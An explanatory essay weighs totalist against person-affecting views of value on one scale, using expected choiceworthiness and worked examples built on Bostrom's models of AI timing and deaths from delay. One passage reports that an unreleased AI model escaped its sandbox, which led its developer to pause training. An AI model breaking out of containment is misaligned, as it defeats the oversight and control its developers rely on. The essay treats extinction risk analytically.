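# Comparing totalist and person-affecting values on one scale when deciding how fast to build AI

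## Totalism, person-affecting views and the choice of how fast to build AI

Slower development of advanced AI may leave time for safety research and so lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. But it delays the medicine that AI might make possible, and people whom that medicine could have saved die in the meantime. The right pace depends partly on facts about risk and medicine. It also depends on ethics, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss.

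Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the greater the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, creating happy people is not in itself an improvement, and outcomes matter only for how they affect people who already exist or will exist anyway. Someone unsure which view is right still has to favour some pace of AI development. One argument puts the two views on a single scale on the grounds that both give a present person's welfare the same value. According to this argument, the loss of the future is so much worse on that scale than the deaths from delay that even a modest degree of belief in totalism favours going slowly.

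In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have bypass surgery. The operation may kill him immediately. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but he could die in the meantime, and for the world as a whole, waiting means 170,000 deaths a day. In Bostrom's model, the chance of catastrophe falls as safety research continues, while people keep dying at the present rate until superintelligence is successfully launched. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that the best delay is typically no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. He leaves for later work the question of how long to wait if all possible future generations count. In a footnote, however, he cites his 2003 result that even very long delays can be best by that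 standard if they lower existential risk. The choice of whom to count can therefore matter as much as the estimates of risk.

AI developers already face this choice. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again for 11 days in September (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That month Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He also predicted there that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On 30 November he said that Anthropic had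 delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

### Whose welfare each view counts

Population axiology is the part of ethics that ranks outcomes as better or worse when different people, or different numbers of people, exist in them. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, write the main candidates as value functions, rules that assign each outcome X a number V(X). For totalism, which they call the Total View, the rule is

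V(X) = X̄ × |X|

where |X| is the number of people who ever live in X and X̄ is their average welfare. Average times number is just the sum. A world of ten people who average 30 has a value of 300. Add an eleventh person with a welfare of 5, leave everyone else as they were, and the value rises to 305, even though the average has dropped. This is a ranking of outcomes and no more: a totalist in this sense can still deny that people must always bring about the best outcome they can.

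Person-affecting views start from doubt that adding that eleventh person makes the outcome better. Greaves and Ord quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." By this slogan, curing a living patient is an improvement, but having a child who will enjoy life is neither better nor worse than not having the child.

The slogan leaves open who counts, and different answers give different person-affecting views. On one view, everyone who will exist whichever option one picks counts. The simplest answer is that only people who exist at the time of choice count. This is the present-only view, which the literature calls presentism. Its value function has the same form as the totalist one, average times number, but includes only the people in X who presently exist.

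Two letters make the comparison easier. Let P be the total welfare of present people, and F the total welfare of future people, meaning those who come into existence after the choice. Then the value of an outcome is

- on totalism, P + F
- on the present-only view, P.

Greaves and Ord's definition of presentism in words includes past people, but their formula covers only people who presently exist. This mismatch doesn't affect decisions. No choice today changes how past lives went, so past people's welfare adds the same amount to every option and drops out of any comparison.

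Delay lowers P because some people die whom earlier medicine would have saved. If delay also reduces the risk of extinction, that reduction raises both P, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, and F, because it would leave no future people. (P and F are expected amounts, averaged over the possible outcomes by probability, since nobody knows whether extinction will happen.) Someone who holds the present-only view therefore also has a strong reason to fear extinction, but only for the sake of people now alive. When a delay helps present people more than it harms them, both views favour it and nobody has to weigh P against F. The views conflict over delays that leave present people worse off on balance and future people better off by more.

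Greaves and Ord study a simpler version of this conflict, a choice between "Safe" and "Risky". Risky gives present people slightly better lives for certain but creates a small chance that no later generation will exist. Present people keep their gain even if extinction follows, so P is always higher under Risky, and F is the only reason to choose Safe. The choice about AI is less clear-cut because the feared catastrophe could happen within the lifetimes of the people choosing.

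How much a delay adds to F also depends on what people do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers and governments can change the size of the risk, and rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If the odds were fixed, waiting would lead to deaths without making the launch safer.

### Choosing without knowing which view is right

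Both views have implications unwelcome enough that certainty in either is unjustified. Totalism leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world of billions of very well-off people, there is a better world with far more people, all of whose lives are barely worth living. Several philosophers have since proved impossibility theorems. Greaves and Ord summarise these as showing that any theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has some other unwelcome implication. For example, it may rank outcomes in a circle, or imply that adding people with bad lives is better than adding people with good ones. Greaves and Ord infer that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain.

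A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). One way to act on credences is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Greaves and Ord object that this rule works badly when there are many theories. Someone whose favourite theory has a credence of only 10 per cent may choose an option that she is 90 per cent sure is much worse than another. The rule also gives her no reason to find out what the other theories imply, even those she finds nearly as plausible.

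They prefer to treat moral uncertainty the way people commonly treat uncertainty about facts. One multiplies an option's value on each theory by one's credence in that theory, then adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected choiceworthiness (Greaves and Ord call it expected moral value), and the best option is the one with the highest sum.

Suppose that waiting, compared with launching early, lowers P by 10 and raises F by 30. The numbers are invented and the unit does not matter yet. On totalism waiting is better by 20. On the present-only view it is worse by 10. With a credence of one half in each, the difference in expected choiceworthiness is

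½ × 20 + ½ × (−10) = +5

and waiting wins. Lower the credence in totalism to 0.2 and the sum becomes 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, so launching early wins. The two options tie when the credence in totalism is exactly one third.

There is a shorter way to get these answers. P counts on both theories, so the change in P enters the sum in full whatever the credences are. F counts only on totalism, so the change in F enters at a discount equal to the credence in totalism. With c for that credence, the case for waiting is

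−10 + c × 30

and waiting is better whenever this comes out above zero. At c = 0.4 the result is +2. Someone who thinks totalism is probably false should still, on this method, do what totalism favours, because more is at stake on totalism than on its rival.

Greaves and Ord point out that people reason this way about ordinary risks. Nobody should take a bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs £1,000 if it lands tails, even though the two are equally likely. A cyclist locks her bike outside the office even if the chance of theft on a given day is under 5 per cent, because locking it takes so little effort. In the extreme case, a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on the choice, so even if someone has a credence of 0.999 in it, the remaining 0.001 determines what to do. The present-only view is in this position whenever a choice affects F but not P.

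The method works only for moral theories on which one can say how many times larger one difference in value is than another. Greaves and Ord also exclude theories with cyclic rankings and theories on which some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other. They admit that the last exclusion is moderately large in practice.

### Why the sum needs a common scale

Adding a value of 20 on one theory to a value of −10 on another makes sense only if both values use the same unit. Greaves and Ord show what goes wrong otherwise, using a case with two possible populations in which totalism conflicts with the Average View. The Average View values an outcome by the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it.

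| Population | Average welfare | Number of people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

On the Average View A is better, by 25. On totalism B is better, by 200. Someone with a credence of one half in each might read the numbers straight off the table and calculate

½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = +87.5

which favours B. Now write the Average View's values as 50 million and 25 million, and leave the totalist ones as they were. The sum becomes

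½ × (25,000,000 − 50,000,000) + ½ × (400 − 200) = −12,499,900

and A wins by a huge margin. Such a large factor is not even necessary. Multiplying the Average View's numbers by 8 produces a tie, and anything above 8 reverses the verdict.

If a moral theory consists only of its ranking of outcomes and the ratios between its differences in value, 50 and 50 million describe the Average View equally well, because both versions have the same ranking and ratios. For example, if a third population, C, has an average welfare of 40, A beats C by 10 and C beats B by 15, a ratio of two to three. Multiplying everything by a million makes the gaps 10 million and 15 million, which is still two to three. Similarly, the same rise in temperature is a larger number of degrees in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. The fact that 50 was the figure in the table doesn't make it a better choice. An average is welfare per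 person and a total is welfare, so the same number in the two columns is no evidence of the same importance.

The example about waiting can be rescaled in the same way. Its figures look less arbitrary, since P and P + F are both sums of welfare. Still, multiplying the present-only view's values by any positive number k changes neither its ranking of the options nor the ratios between those values. With a credence of one half in each theory, the expected advantage of waiting over launching early becomes ½ × 20 − ½ × 10k. At k = 1 this is the +5 from before. At k = 2 the options tie, and at k = 3 launching early wins by 5.

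How large the future must be to favour waiting depends on k. Greaves and Ord prove that, in their choice between Safe and Risky, as the number of possible future people grows without limit, the advantage of Safe on totalism also grows without limit, while the advantage of Risky on the rival theories they consider stays below a fixed bound. So for any fixed scale and any credence in totalism above zero, a large enough future makes Safe the better choice. This result fixes the scale first and then lets the future grow. Suppose the credence in totalism is 0.01 and waiting makes present people worse off by 10. With k = 1, waiting is better if it adds more than 1,000 to F. With k = 1,000, it has to add more than 990,010. The actual future has some particular expected size, and for any such size, a large enough k reverses a verdict in favour of waiting.

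Some philosophers conclude that nothing fixes k and that such comparisons are meaningless. Greaves and Ord agree that the method would be "doomed" if nothing constrained k. But they reject that premise and hold that comparing two theories must involve more than each theory's own ranking and ratios.

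## How agreement between two theories can set a common scale

We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both scales assign numbers to the same events. The gap between water freezing and boiling is 100 degrees Celsius and 180 degrees Fahrenheit, so a Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree. One way to compare two moral theories is to use options on which they already agree in place of freezing and boiling water. Greaves and Ord call this three-step method the content-based approach. It is also called common-ground scaling.

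1. Find a set of options within which the theories agree on every ratio between differences in value. For example, if the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C on one theory, it must be twice as large on the other. This is ratio agreement.
2. Pick two options in the set and treat the difference in value between them as equally large on both theories. Whatever makes that difference, such as an extra year of life for someone, is the anchor.
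3. Use each theory's own ratios to value all other options in the same unit, including the options on which the theories disagree.

The second step needs a justification, because Celsius and Fahrenheit also agree on all ratios between temperature differences, yet their degrees differ in size. Greaves and Ord say only that the content of the theories may give grounds for this step.

### One equated difference is enough

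Write V₁ and V₂ for the value functions of two theories. Adding a constant to V₂ changes no comparison, so the only thing left to fix is k, the number that multiplies V₂. Take two options A and B, with A better than B on both theories, and set the differences equal:

V₁(A) − V₁(B) = k × [V₂(A) − V₂(B)]

Dividing gives

k = [V₁(A) − V₁(B)] / [V₂(A) − V₂(B)]

Because k is a single positive number, it fully determines the common scale. For any other options C and D, the difference in value on the second theory, in the first theory's unit, is k × [V₂(C) − V₂(D)].

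Ratio agreement guarantees that it doesn't matter which pair from the set one equates. Let X and Y be any other pair in it. The theories agree on how the gap between X and Y compares with the gap between A and B, which means that

[V₁(X) − V₁(Y)] / [V₁(A) − V₁(B)] = [V₂(X) − V₂(Y)] / [V₂(A) − V₂(B)]

Rearranging gives V₁(X) − V₁(Y) = k × [V₂(X) − V₂(Y)], with the same k as before. If the theories had disagreed about some ratio in the set, two pairs would have given different scales.

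Totalism and the present-only view have ratio agreement over all options that leave future people's welfare, F, unchanged. Suppose someone expresses the present-only view's values in arbitrary points, with seven points for each unit of present people's welfare, P.

| Option | P | F | Totalism | Present-only view, in points | Present-only view, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 100 |
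| Y | 110 | 500 | 610 | 770 | 110 |
| Z | 130 | 500 | 630 | 910 | 130 |
| W | 90 | 800 | 890 | 630 | 90 |

The first three options have the same F. On both views, the gap between Y and Z is twice the gap between X and Y (20 against 10 on totalism, 140 against 70 points on the present-only view). Setting the gap between X and Y equal on both views gives 10 = k × 70, so k is one seventh. The same k applies to option W, which lies outside the set. Compared with X, W is better by 290 on totalism and worse by 70 points on the present-only view, which is 10 on the common scale. The result doesn't depend on the size of a point. With a million points to the unit instead of seven, k would have been one millionth, and W would still have been worse by 10 on the present-only view.

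The procedure needs only two outcomes that differ in the right way, and these can be imaginary because a value function covers imaginary outcomes too. It therefore works even though hardly any real policy leaves the future exactly as it would otherwise have been.

### Matching ratios

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, needed a common scale to answer theories that make ethical questions unimportant, such as nihilism. He argued that someone deciding whether to act on a theory should consider both its probability and its disparity, meaning the difference between the value of its best option and the average value of the others. Comparing disparities across theories requires a shared unit, and Ross suggested finding one by looking for a pair of options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories.

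He also suggested working backwards from judgments about which choice is rational. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours A and 90 per cent in a theory that favours B, and choosing A still seems rational. Then the difference in value between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, objects that this does not explain why the values compare as they do. The method would also help little in deciding how fast to build AI, because people disagree about which choice is rational.

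In *What to do when you don't know what to do*, Sepielli (2009) developed the first idea using what he called background rankings. In Tarsney's summary, one finds a set of options on which the theories have ratio agreement, and infers from the matching ratios that the differences in value are the same size in both theories. That set is the background ranking, and the theories can disagree about everything else.

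For example, two theories might agree that the gap between murder and theft is nine times the gap between theft and a harmless lie. Suppose murder, theft and the lie have values of −100, −10 and 0 on the first theory, and −50, −5 and 0 on the second. Eating meat is not wrong on the first theory, so its value is 0, but on the second its value is −20. Equating the gaps means doubling the second theory's numbers, which puts eating meat at −40, four times as bad as theft. For someone with a credence of 0.2 in the second theory, eating meat would then have an expected choiceworthiness of 0.2 × (−40) = −8, slightly less bad than theft at −10.

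This method requires very little agreement between the theories, which can differ on why murder is wrong and on what makes anything valuable. Sepielli later dropped the method because different sets of options can yield conflicting scales for the same two theories.

### Shared content

Ratios can match by coincidence. Suppose that on one theory, curing patients is good because it adds to their welfare. On another, welfare has no value, but every kept promise is equally valuable, and doctors have promised to cure their patients. If all cures add equal welfare, both theories imply that curing two patients is twice as good as curing one, and curing three is three times as good. Sepielli's 2009 proposal would therefore equate the value of a cure across the theories. But nothing in either theory suggests that the welfare gained from a cure is worth exactly as much as a kept promise.

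Tarsney instead bases the comparison on shared content, which requires both theories to value the same thing on the same grounds. In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), his doctoral dissertation, he says a theory's content includes both its values and the claims that justify or explain them.

His main example is a woman called Clara. She is certain that people should bring about as much value as possible and that pleasure is valuable in itself, but she is unsure whether beauty is too. She divides her credence between two theories. On the first, only pleasure counts. On the second, beauty counts as well, and there is an exchange rate between the two. Tarsney calls an arbitrary unit of pleasure a hedon, and defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty worth as much as one hedon on the second theory. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, an option with h hedons and a aesthetons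 has an expected choiceworthiness of

p × h + (1 − p) × (h + a) = h + (1 − p) × a

Clara should count pleasure in full and multiply the value of beauty by 1 − p, her credence that beauty matters. Suppose p is 0.7, and she can fund either a funfair that yields 30 hedons or a garden that yields 20 hedons and 50 aesthetons. The funfair scores 30 and the garden scores 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 35, so she should fund the garden, even though she thinks its beauty is probably worth nothing.

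Her two theories give the same account of why pleasure is good, and she has no doubts about it, so she can treat a hedon as a fixed quantity. However, Tarsney assumes that a hedon has the same kind and degree of value on both theories, and grants that this assumption can be false.

The method also works for more than two theories. If Clara has a credence of 0.5 that beauty is worthless, 0.3 that a certain amount of it is worth one hedon, and 0.2 that the same amount is worth four, then with pleasure as the anchor, that amount has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1 hedons. Tarsney argues that even theories with no valued good in common can be comparable if a further theory connects them. For example, a theory on which only pleasure has value shares no anchor with one on which only knowledge has value. But if Clara also has some credence in a theory on which both have value and a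 unit of knowledge is worth two hedons, she can use that exchange rate to compare the first two theories. Sixty units of knowledge on the knowledge-only theory are then worth 120 hedons on the pleasure-only theory. This works only if the exchange rate is the same on every theory she takes seriously on which both goods have value.

Tarsney's case of Simone shows how a theory's grounds can settle which people matter the same amount on two theories. Simone is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism, which gives everyone's interests equal weight, or a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below a certain level of well-being. The second theory could mean that badly-off people matter more than utilitarians think, or that well-off people matter less. Its ratios are the same on both readings, so to choose between them Simone has to ask why the theory doubles the weight. If fairness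 is a separate value that gives an additional reason to help badly-off people, then well-off people matter the same amount on both theories and can anchor the common scale. If the reason is instead that people who already have enough can no longer demand that others care about their interests equally, then badly-off people are the anchor.

The choice of anchor can change what Simone should do. Suppose she has a credence of one half in each theory and can give either 10 units of welfare to someone below the threshold or 14 units to someone above it. With well-off people as the anchor, the first gift is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 and the second is worth 14, so she should choose the first. With badly-off people as the anchor, the first is worth 10 and the second is worth ½ × 14 + ½ × 7 = 10.5, so she should choose the second.

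If the double weight has no deeper explanation, Tarsney thinks Simone may still be able to say that, compared with utilitarianism, the second theory gives badly-off people at least as much weight and well-off people no more. The weight of a badly-off person's interests on the second theory, divided by their weight on utilitarianism, is then a ratio r between 1 and 2. He calls this rough comparability, and it is sometimes enough for a decision. If the second gift had been 12 units instead of 14, the first would have been the better choice at both ends of the range.

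Tarsney calls a cluster of theories whose common features permit such comparisons a "comparability class". More exactly, a comparability class consists of all the complete moral theories that are comparable with some given theory. He assumes that if one theory is comparable with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is comparable with the third. On that assumption, no theory belongs to two different classes.

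Two theories can also share a rule about risk rather than a good that they both value. Tarsney imagines David, who believes that some acts are absolutely forbidden and that a prohibition applies whenever an act is more likely than not to violate it. The only way David can stop Thomas from killing ten innocent people is to kill him. But Thomas may be innocent, and David is unsure whether one may kill an innocent person who poses a threat. If he is 80 per cent confident that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60 per cent confident that killing an innocent threat is forbidden, the probability of violating a prohibition is 0.48. This is below one half, so he may kill Thomas. Both theories to which David gives credence include the one-half threshold, and he applies it to his moral and factual doubt together, without adding up any values.

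Tarsney admits that comparability classes may be few and small. He doubts, for instance, that someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing can weigh the two against each other, so she may have to go with her best guess. But a few such failures don't justify sceptics in rejecting all weighing of theories. Similarly, an investor who finds family and patriotism impossible to compare has no reason to stop comparing expected returns.

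### Theories that differ only over who counts

People make comparisons like Clara's in ordinary moral talk. Someone who says "if animals have rights, killing them is far worse than I thought" is comparing two moral views, and she doesn't mean to revise her opinion of how bad it is to kill a human. The views differ on one issue, and she assumes everything else matters as much as before.

An example from the literature on moral uncertainty applies the same thought to complete theories. Humans-only utilitarianism tells people to maximise the total welfare of human beings. All-sentient-creatures utilitarianism has the same account of what welfare is, but includes animals in the total. Suppose that on this second theory an animal life is worth half a human life. There are two ways to put the theories on one scale:

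| World | Humans-only | All creatures, human lives as anchor | All creatures, scaled by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

With human lives as the anchor, 100 humans have the same value on both theories, and the 800 animals add 400 on the second. Scaling by range instead makes the gap between the best and worst options equal across theories, regardless of what the worlds contain. Here that means dividing the second theory's values by five, so a human life has only a fifth of the value on the second theory that it has on the first. Scaling by variance, which equalises how widely values spread around their average, also ignores what the worlds contain.

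The difference matters when someone with a credence of one half in each theory can rescue either 20 humans or 100 animals. With human lives as the anchor, the humans score 20 and the animals score ½ × 50 = 25, which favours rescuing the animals. On the range scale, the humans score ½ × 20 + ½ × 4 = 12 and the animals score ½ × 10 = 5, which favours rescuing the humans. The first result is easier to defend because a person who comes to believe that animals count has learned nothing new about humans. She would sensibly conclude that the world contains more value than she had realised, but on the range scale she would have to conclude that people matter less.

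Future people can take the place of the animals in this example. Greaves and Ord say that totalism and the present-only view seem to agree about the nature of value but disagree about whose welfare has it. They suggest counting a unit of well-being for someone who already exists equally on both views, so that improving that person's health or lengthening her life has the same value on each. Giving the same benefit to ten future people is then worth ten times as much on totalism and nothing on the present-only view.

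This comparison looks as obvious as the one between the two utilitarian theories. It meets both Sepielli's condition and Tarsney's stricter one, provided that a present person's welfare is good for the same reason on both views. Someone unsure only about who counts is then in Clara's position, with present people's welfare replacing pleasure and future people's welfare replacing beauty.

In the earlier choice between waiting and launching early, this anchor sets the multiplier k at 1, and waiting wins if we give the two theories equal credence. Launching early won at k = 3. Keeping that verdict requires holding that a present person's welfare matters three times as much if future people don't count as it does if they do. That view is consistent, but it is a further claim about present people that doesn't follow from denying that future people count.

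## The argument that extinction outweighs the deaths caused by delay

With present people's welfare as the anchor, the argument for building AI slowly has five premises.

1. Totalism and the present-only view value changes in present people's welfare in the same ratios.
2. The two views also give each of these changes the same amount of value.
3. This agreement, and no other, sets the scale for comparing them.
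4. Delaying advanced AI lowers the risk of extinction by enough that the future it can be expected to save is worth more than the lives it costs.
5. Someone unsure which view is right should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

The first three premises together set k, the multiplier on the present-only view's values, at 1. Premise 4 is mostly about AI and medicine. Premise 5 is the rule that Greaves and Ord prefer, and it has critics.

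Write ΔP and ΔF for the expected changes that a delay makes to present and future people's welfare. For someone who divides her credence between the two views, with c in totalism, the expected value of the delay is

c × (ΔP + ΔF) + (1 − c) × k × ΔP

When k is 1, this reduces to the shortcut used earlier for waiting and launching early:

ΔP + c × ΔF

If the delay harms present people and benefits future people, it is the better choice whenever c, the credence in totalism, is greater than the present loss divided by the future gain. For example, if the gain is 100 times the loss, any credence above 1 per cent is enough.

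### Small sacrifices and long futures

For their choice between Safe and Risky, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another 1,000,000 years, with 7 billion new people each century who each live for 100 years. They also suppose that choosing Safe lowers the lifetime welfare of each person in the present generation by 0.1 per cent, and lowers the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000.

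A million years is 10,000 centuries, so the expected number of future people is 10,000 × 7 billion, or 7 × 10¹³. If the present generation also has 7 billion members and the unit is the welfare of one lifetime, then

- ΔP = −0.001 × 7 × 10⁹ = −7 million lifetimes
- ΔF = 0.00001 × 7 × 10¹³ = +700 million lifetimes.

Safe is better than Risky by 693 million lifetimes on totalism, while Risky is better by 7 million on the present-only view. The first difference is 99 times the second, which is the factor Greaves and Ord report. Safe therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness for anyone whose credence in totalism is above 1 per cent. Under Safe, the present generation gives up a thousandth of its welfare to save, on average, a tenth of one generation's welfare.

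They consider a million years a very conservative estimate. Mammal species last one to two million years on average, and the Sun will not dry out the Earth for another billion years. The million years is also an average over possible futures, so a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years would by itself add 10 million years to that average.

Settling other planets would raise the factor much further. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settlements that last 200,000 years, each with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Starting them lowers present people's quality of life by 10 per cent for a century. The settlers' welfare then equals a billion years of Earth's present welfare, while present people lose the equivalent of 10 such years, so the gain is 100 million times the loss. With only 10 settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the gain would still be 50 times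 the loss.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took the future to be larger still. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, has about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support about 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. However, galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small share of the total, while extinction loses everything. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, Bostrom judged that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that utilitarians who care about total welfare should always choose safety over speed.

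Bostrom reached a less definite conclusion about person-affecting utilitarians. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, each present person would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Bostrom thought preventing this would be very important to person-affecting utilitarians but would not outweigh everything else, since poverty and disease are disasters of roughly similar size. If some present people have even a 1 per cent chance of living for perhaps billions of years, they would lose far more through extinction, but also through dying of old age before the technology arrives. Person-affecting utilitarians would have to balance the two dangers, and Bostrom expected this to make them put more emphasis on speed.

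### A five-year delay

The following example about AI combines the future that Greaves and Ord describe with Bostrom's more recent figures for present people. Suppose that a five-year delay lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point, say from 10 to 9 per cent. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people die during the delay. Suppose also that each would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years with the help of AI. The unit is the life-year, one year of life at a fixed quality.

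| Effect of the delay | Calculation | Life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Present people die before the launch | 310 million × 1,400 | −4.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Present people face less risk at the launch | 1% × 8.2 billion × 1,400 | +1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Net change for present people (ΔP) | | −3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Change for future people (ΔF) | 1% × 7 × 10¹³ × 100 | +7 × 10¹³ |

The future gain from delay is about 220 times the net present loss, so delay is the better choice for anyone with a credence of more than about 0.5 per cent in totalism.

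The example assumes that an earlier launch would have prevented every death in those five years, although new treatments would take time to reach people and the launch might go wrong. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the loss in the first row would be a tenth smaller. The example also gives every life-year the same value, including the thousandth year of a single life. It gives future people only 100 years each, but longer lives would not change the total if the population stayed at 7 billion. The one percentage point is also an assumption.

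The conclusion would hold even if humanity's future were much shorter than a million years. With a credence of 10 per cent in totalism, delay is better as long as humanity can expect to last more than about 46,000 years.

The delay deprives 310 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive (3.8 per cent) of their chance of a long life. If it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 3.8 percentage points, present people would be better off on balance, so the delay would be justified on the present-only view too.

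### The best delay for present people alone

The figure of 1,400 years comes from the 2026 paper in which Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that present people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

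(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33.3 per cent. These thresholds apply only when the alternative is never to launch, so they don't justify accepting a 97 per cent risk if a few years of research could reduce it.

Bostrom's next model therefore allows waiting. The risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and 2.5 per cent of present people die each year until the launch, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The delays that maximise present people's life expectancy include the following.

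| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal delay is longest when the starting risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls quickly, there is soon little left to remove, and if it falls very slowly, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the deaths. Bostrom then adjusts for discounting, quality of life and priority for the worse off, which lengthens some delays and shortens others.

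In the rule behind the table, p is the current risk, r is the rate at which it falls and m is the yearly death rate. Waiting reduces the risk by r × p a year but also brings an expected loss of m × (1 − p) a year, because people die who had a 1 − p chance of being saved by the launch. Apart from a small correction for deaths after the launch, the best time to launch is when the two are equal. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best policy for present people on this model is to launch when the chance of killing them all is about 19 per cent, however high the risk was to begin with.

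However, the model's death rate exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. At 2.5 per cent, 205 million of today's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76 per cent of the population. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using 0.76 per cent in Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will climb as they age. Still, it suggests that the present-only view supports longer delays than the table implies.

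Counting only life-years also leaves out part of what present people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out concern for future generations, which Haggstrom himself holds, and doubts that most people would accept anything like these risks in exchange for a very long life. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If frustrating people's wishes for the future makes their own lives go worse, extinction lowers P by more than the lost life-years.

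Bostrom's calculations do not include future people, but the common scale lets us add them. A 10 per cent credence in totalism raises the best delay from eight months to about 49 years, assuming his original death rate, a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, and the future from the five-year example. After 49 years, the risk would be about 0.1 per cent, and roughly 70 per cent of the people now alive would have died.

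### Whether delay makes extinction less likely

All these calculations assume that time makes AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to artificial general intelligence, sets out a reason to doubt this. Progress in alignment research, which aims to make AI act on human goals, may depend on having more capable AI systems to study. If so, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research, and the benefits of delay would be much smaller.

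This doubt is more about when to pause than whether to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system with general intelligence and before they deploy it widely, because they could then test the actual system and use its abilities in their research. He suggests moving quickly to that point and being prepared to slow down there. If he is right, a one-year pause at that stage could reduce the risk more than five years of slower progress now would, and cause about a fifth as many deaths.

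He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative states or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and then people alive today would never get the medicine.

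*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most existential risks, including those from synthetic biology, so delaying it would leave humanity exposed to them for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the others. In the five-year example, suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and that AI would eliminate them. Five more years of exposure would then cancel about half of the one-point benefit, or all of it if the chance were 0.2 per cent a year.

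The total risk from AI also limits how much risk a delay can remove. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI could weaken the case for longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. But the risk would have to be very small to defeat premise 4. With a credence of 10 per cent in totalism, the five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. It couldn't do that if the total risk were below about 1 in 1,600.

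Being wrong about whether the delay lowers or raises the risk matters much more than being wrong about the size of the change. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, future people would still gain about 17 times as many life-years as present people would lose. If it raised the risk by one percentage point, present people would lose 5.5 × 10¹¹ life-years and future people would lose 7 × 10¹³, so both the totalist and person-affecting views would oppose it.

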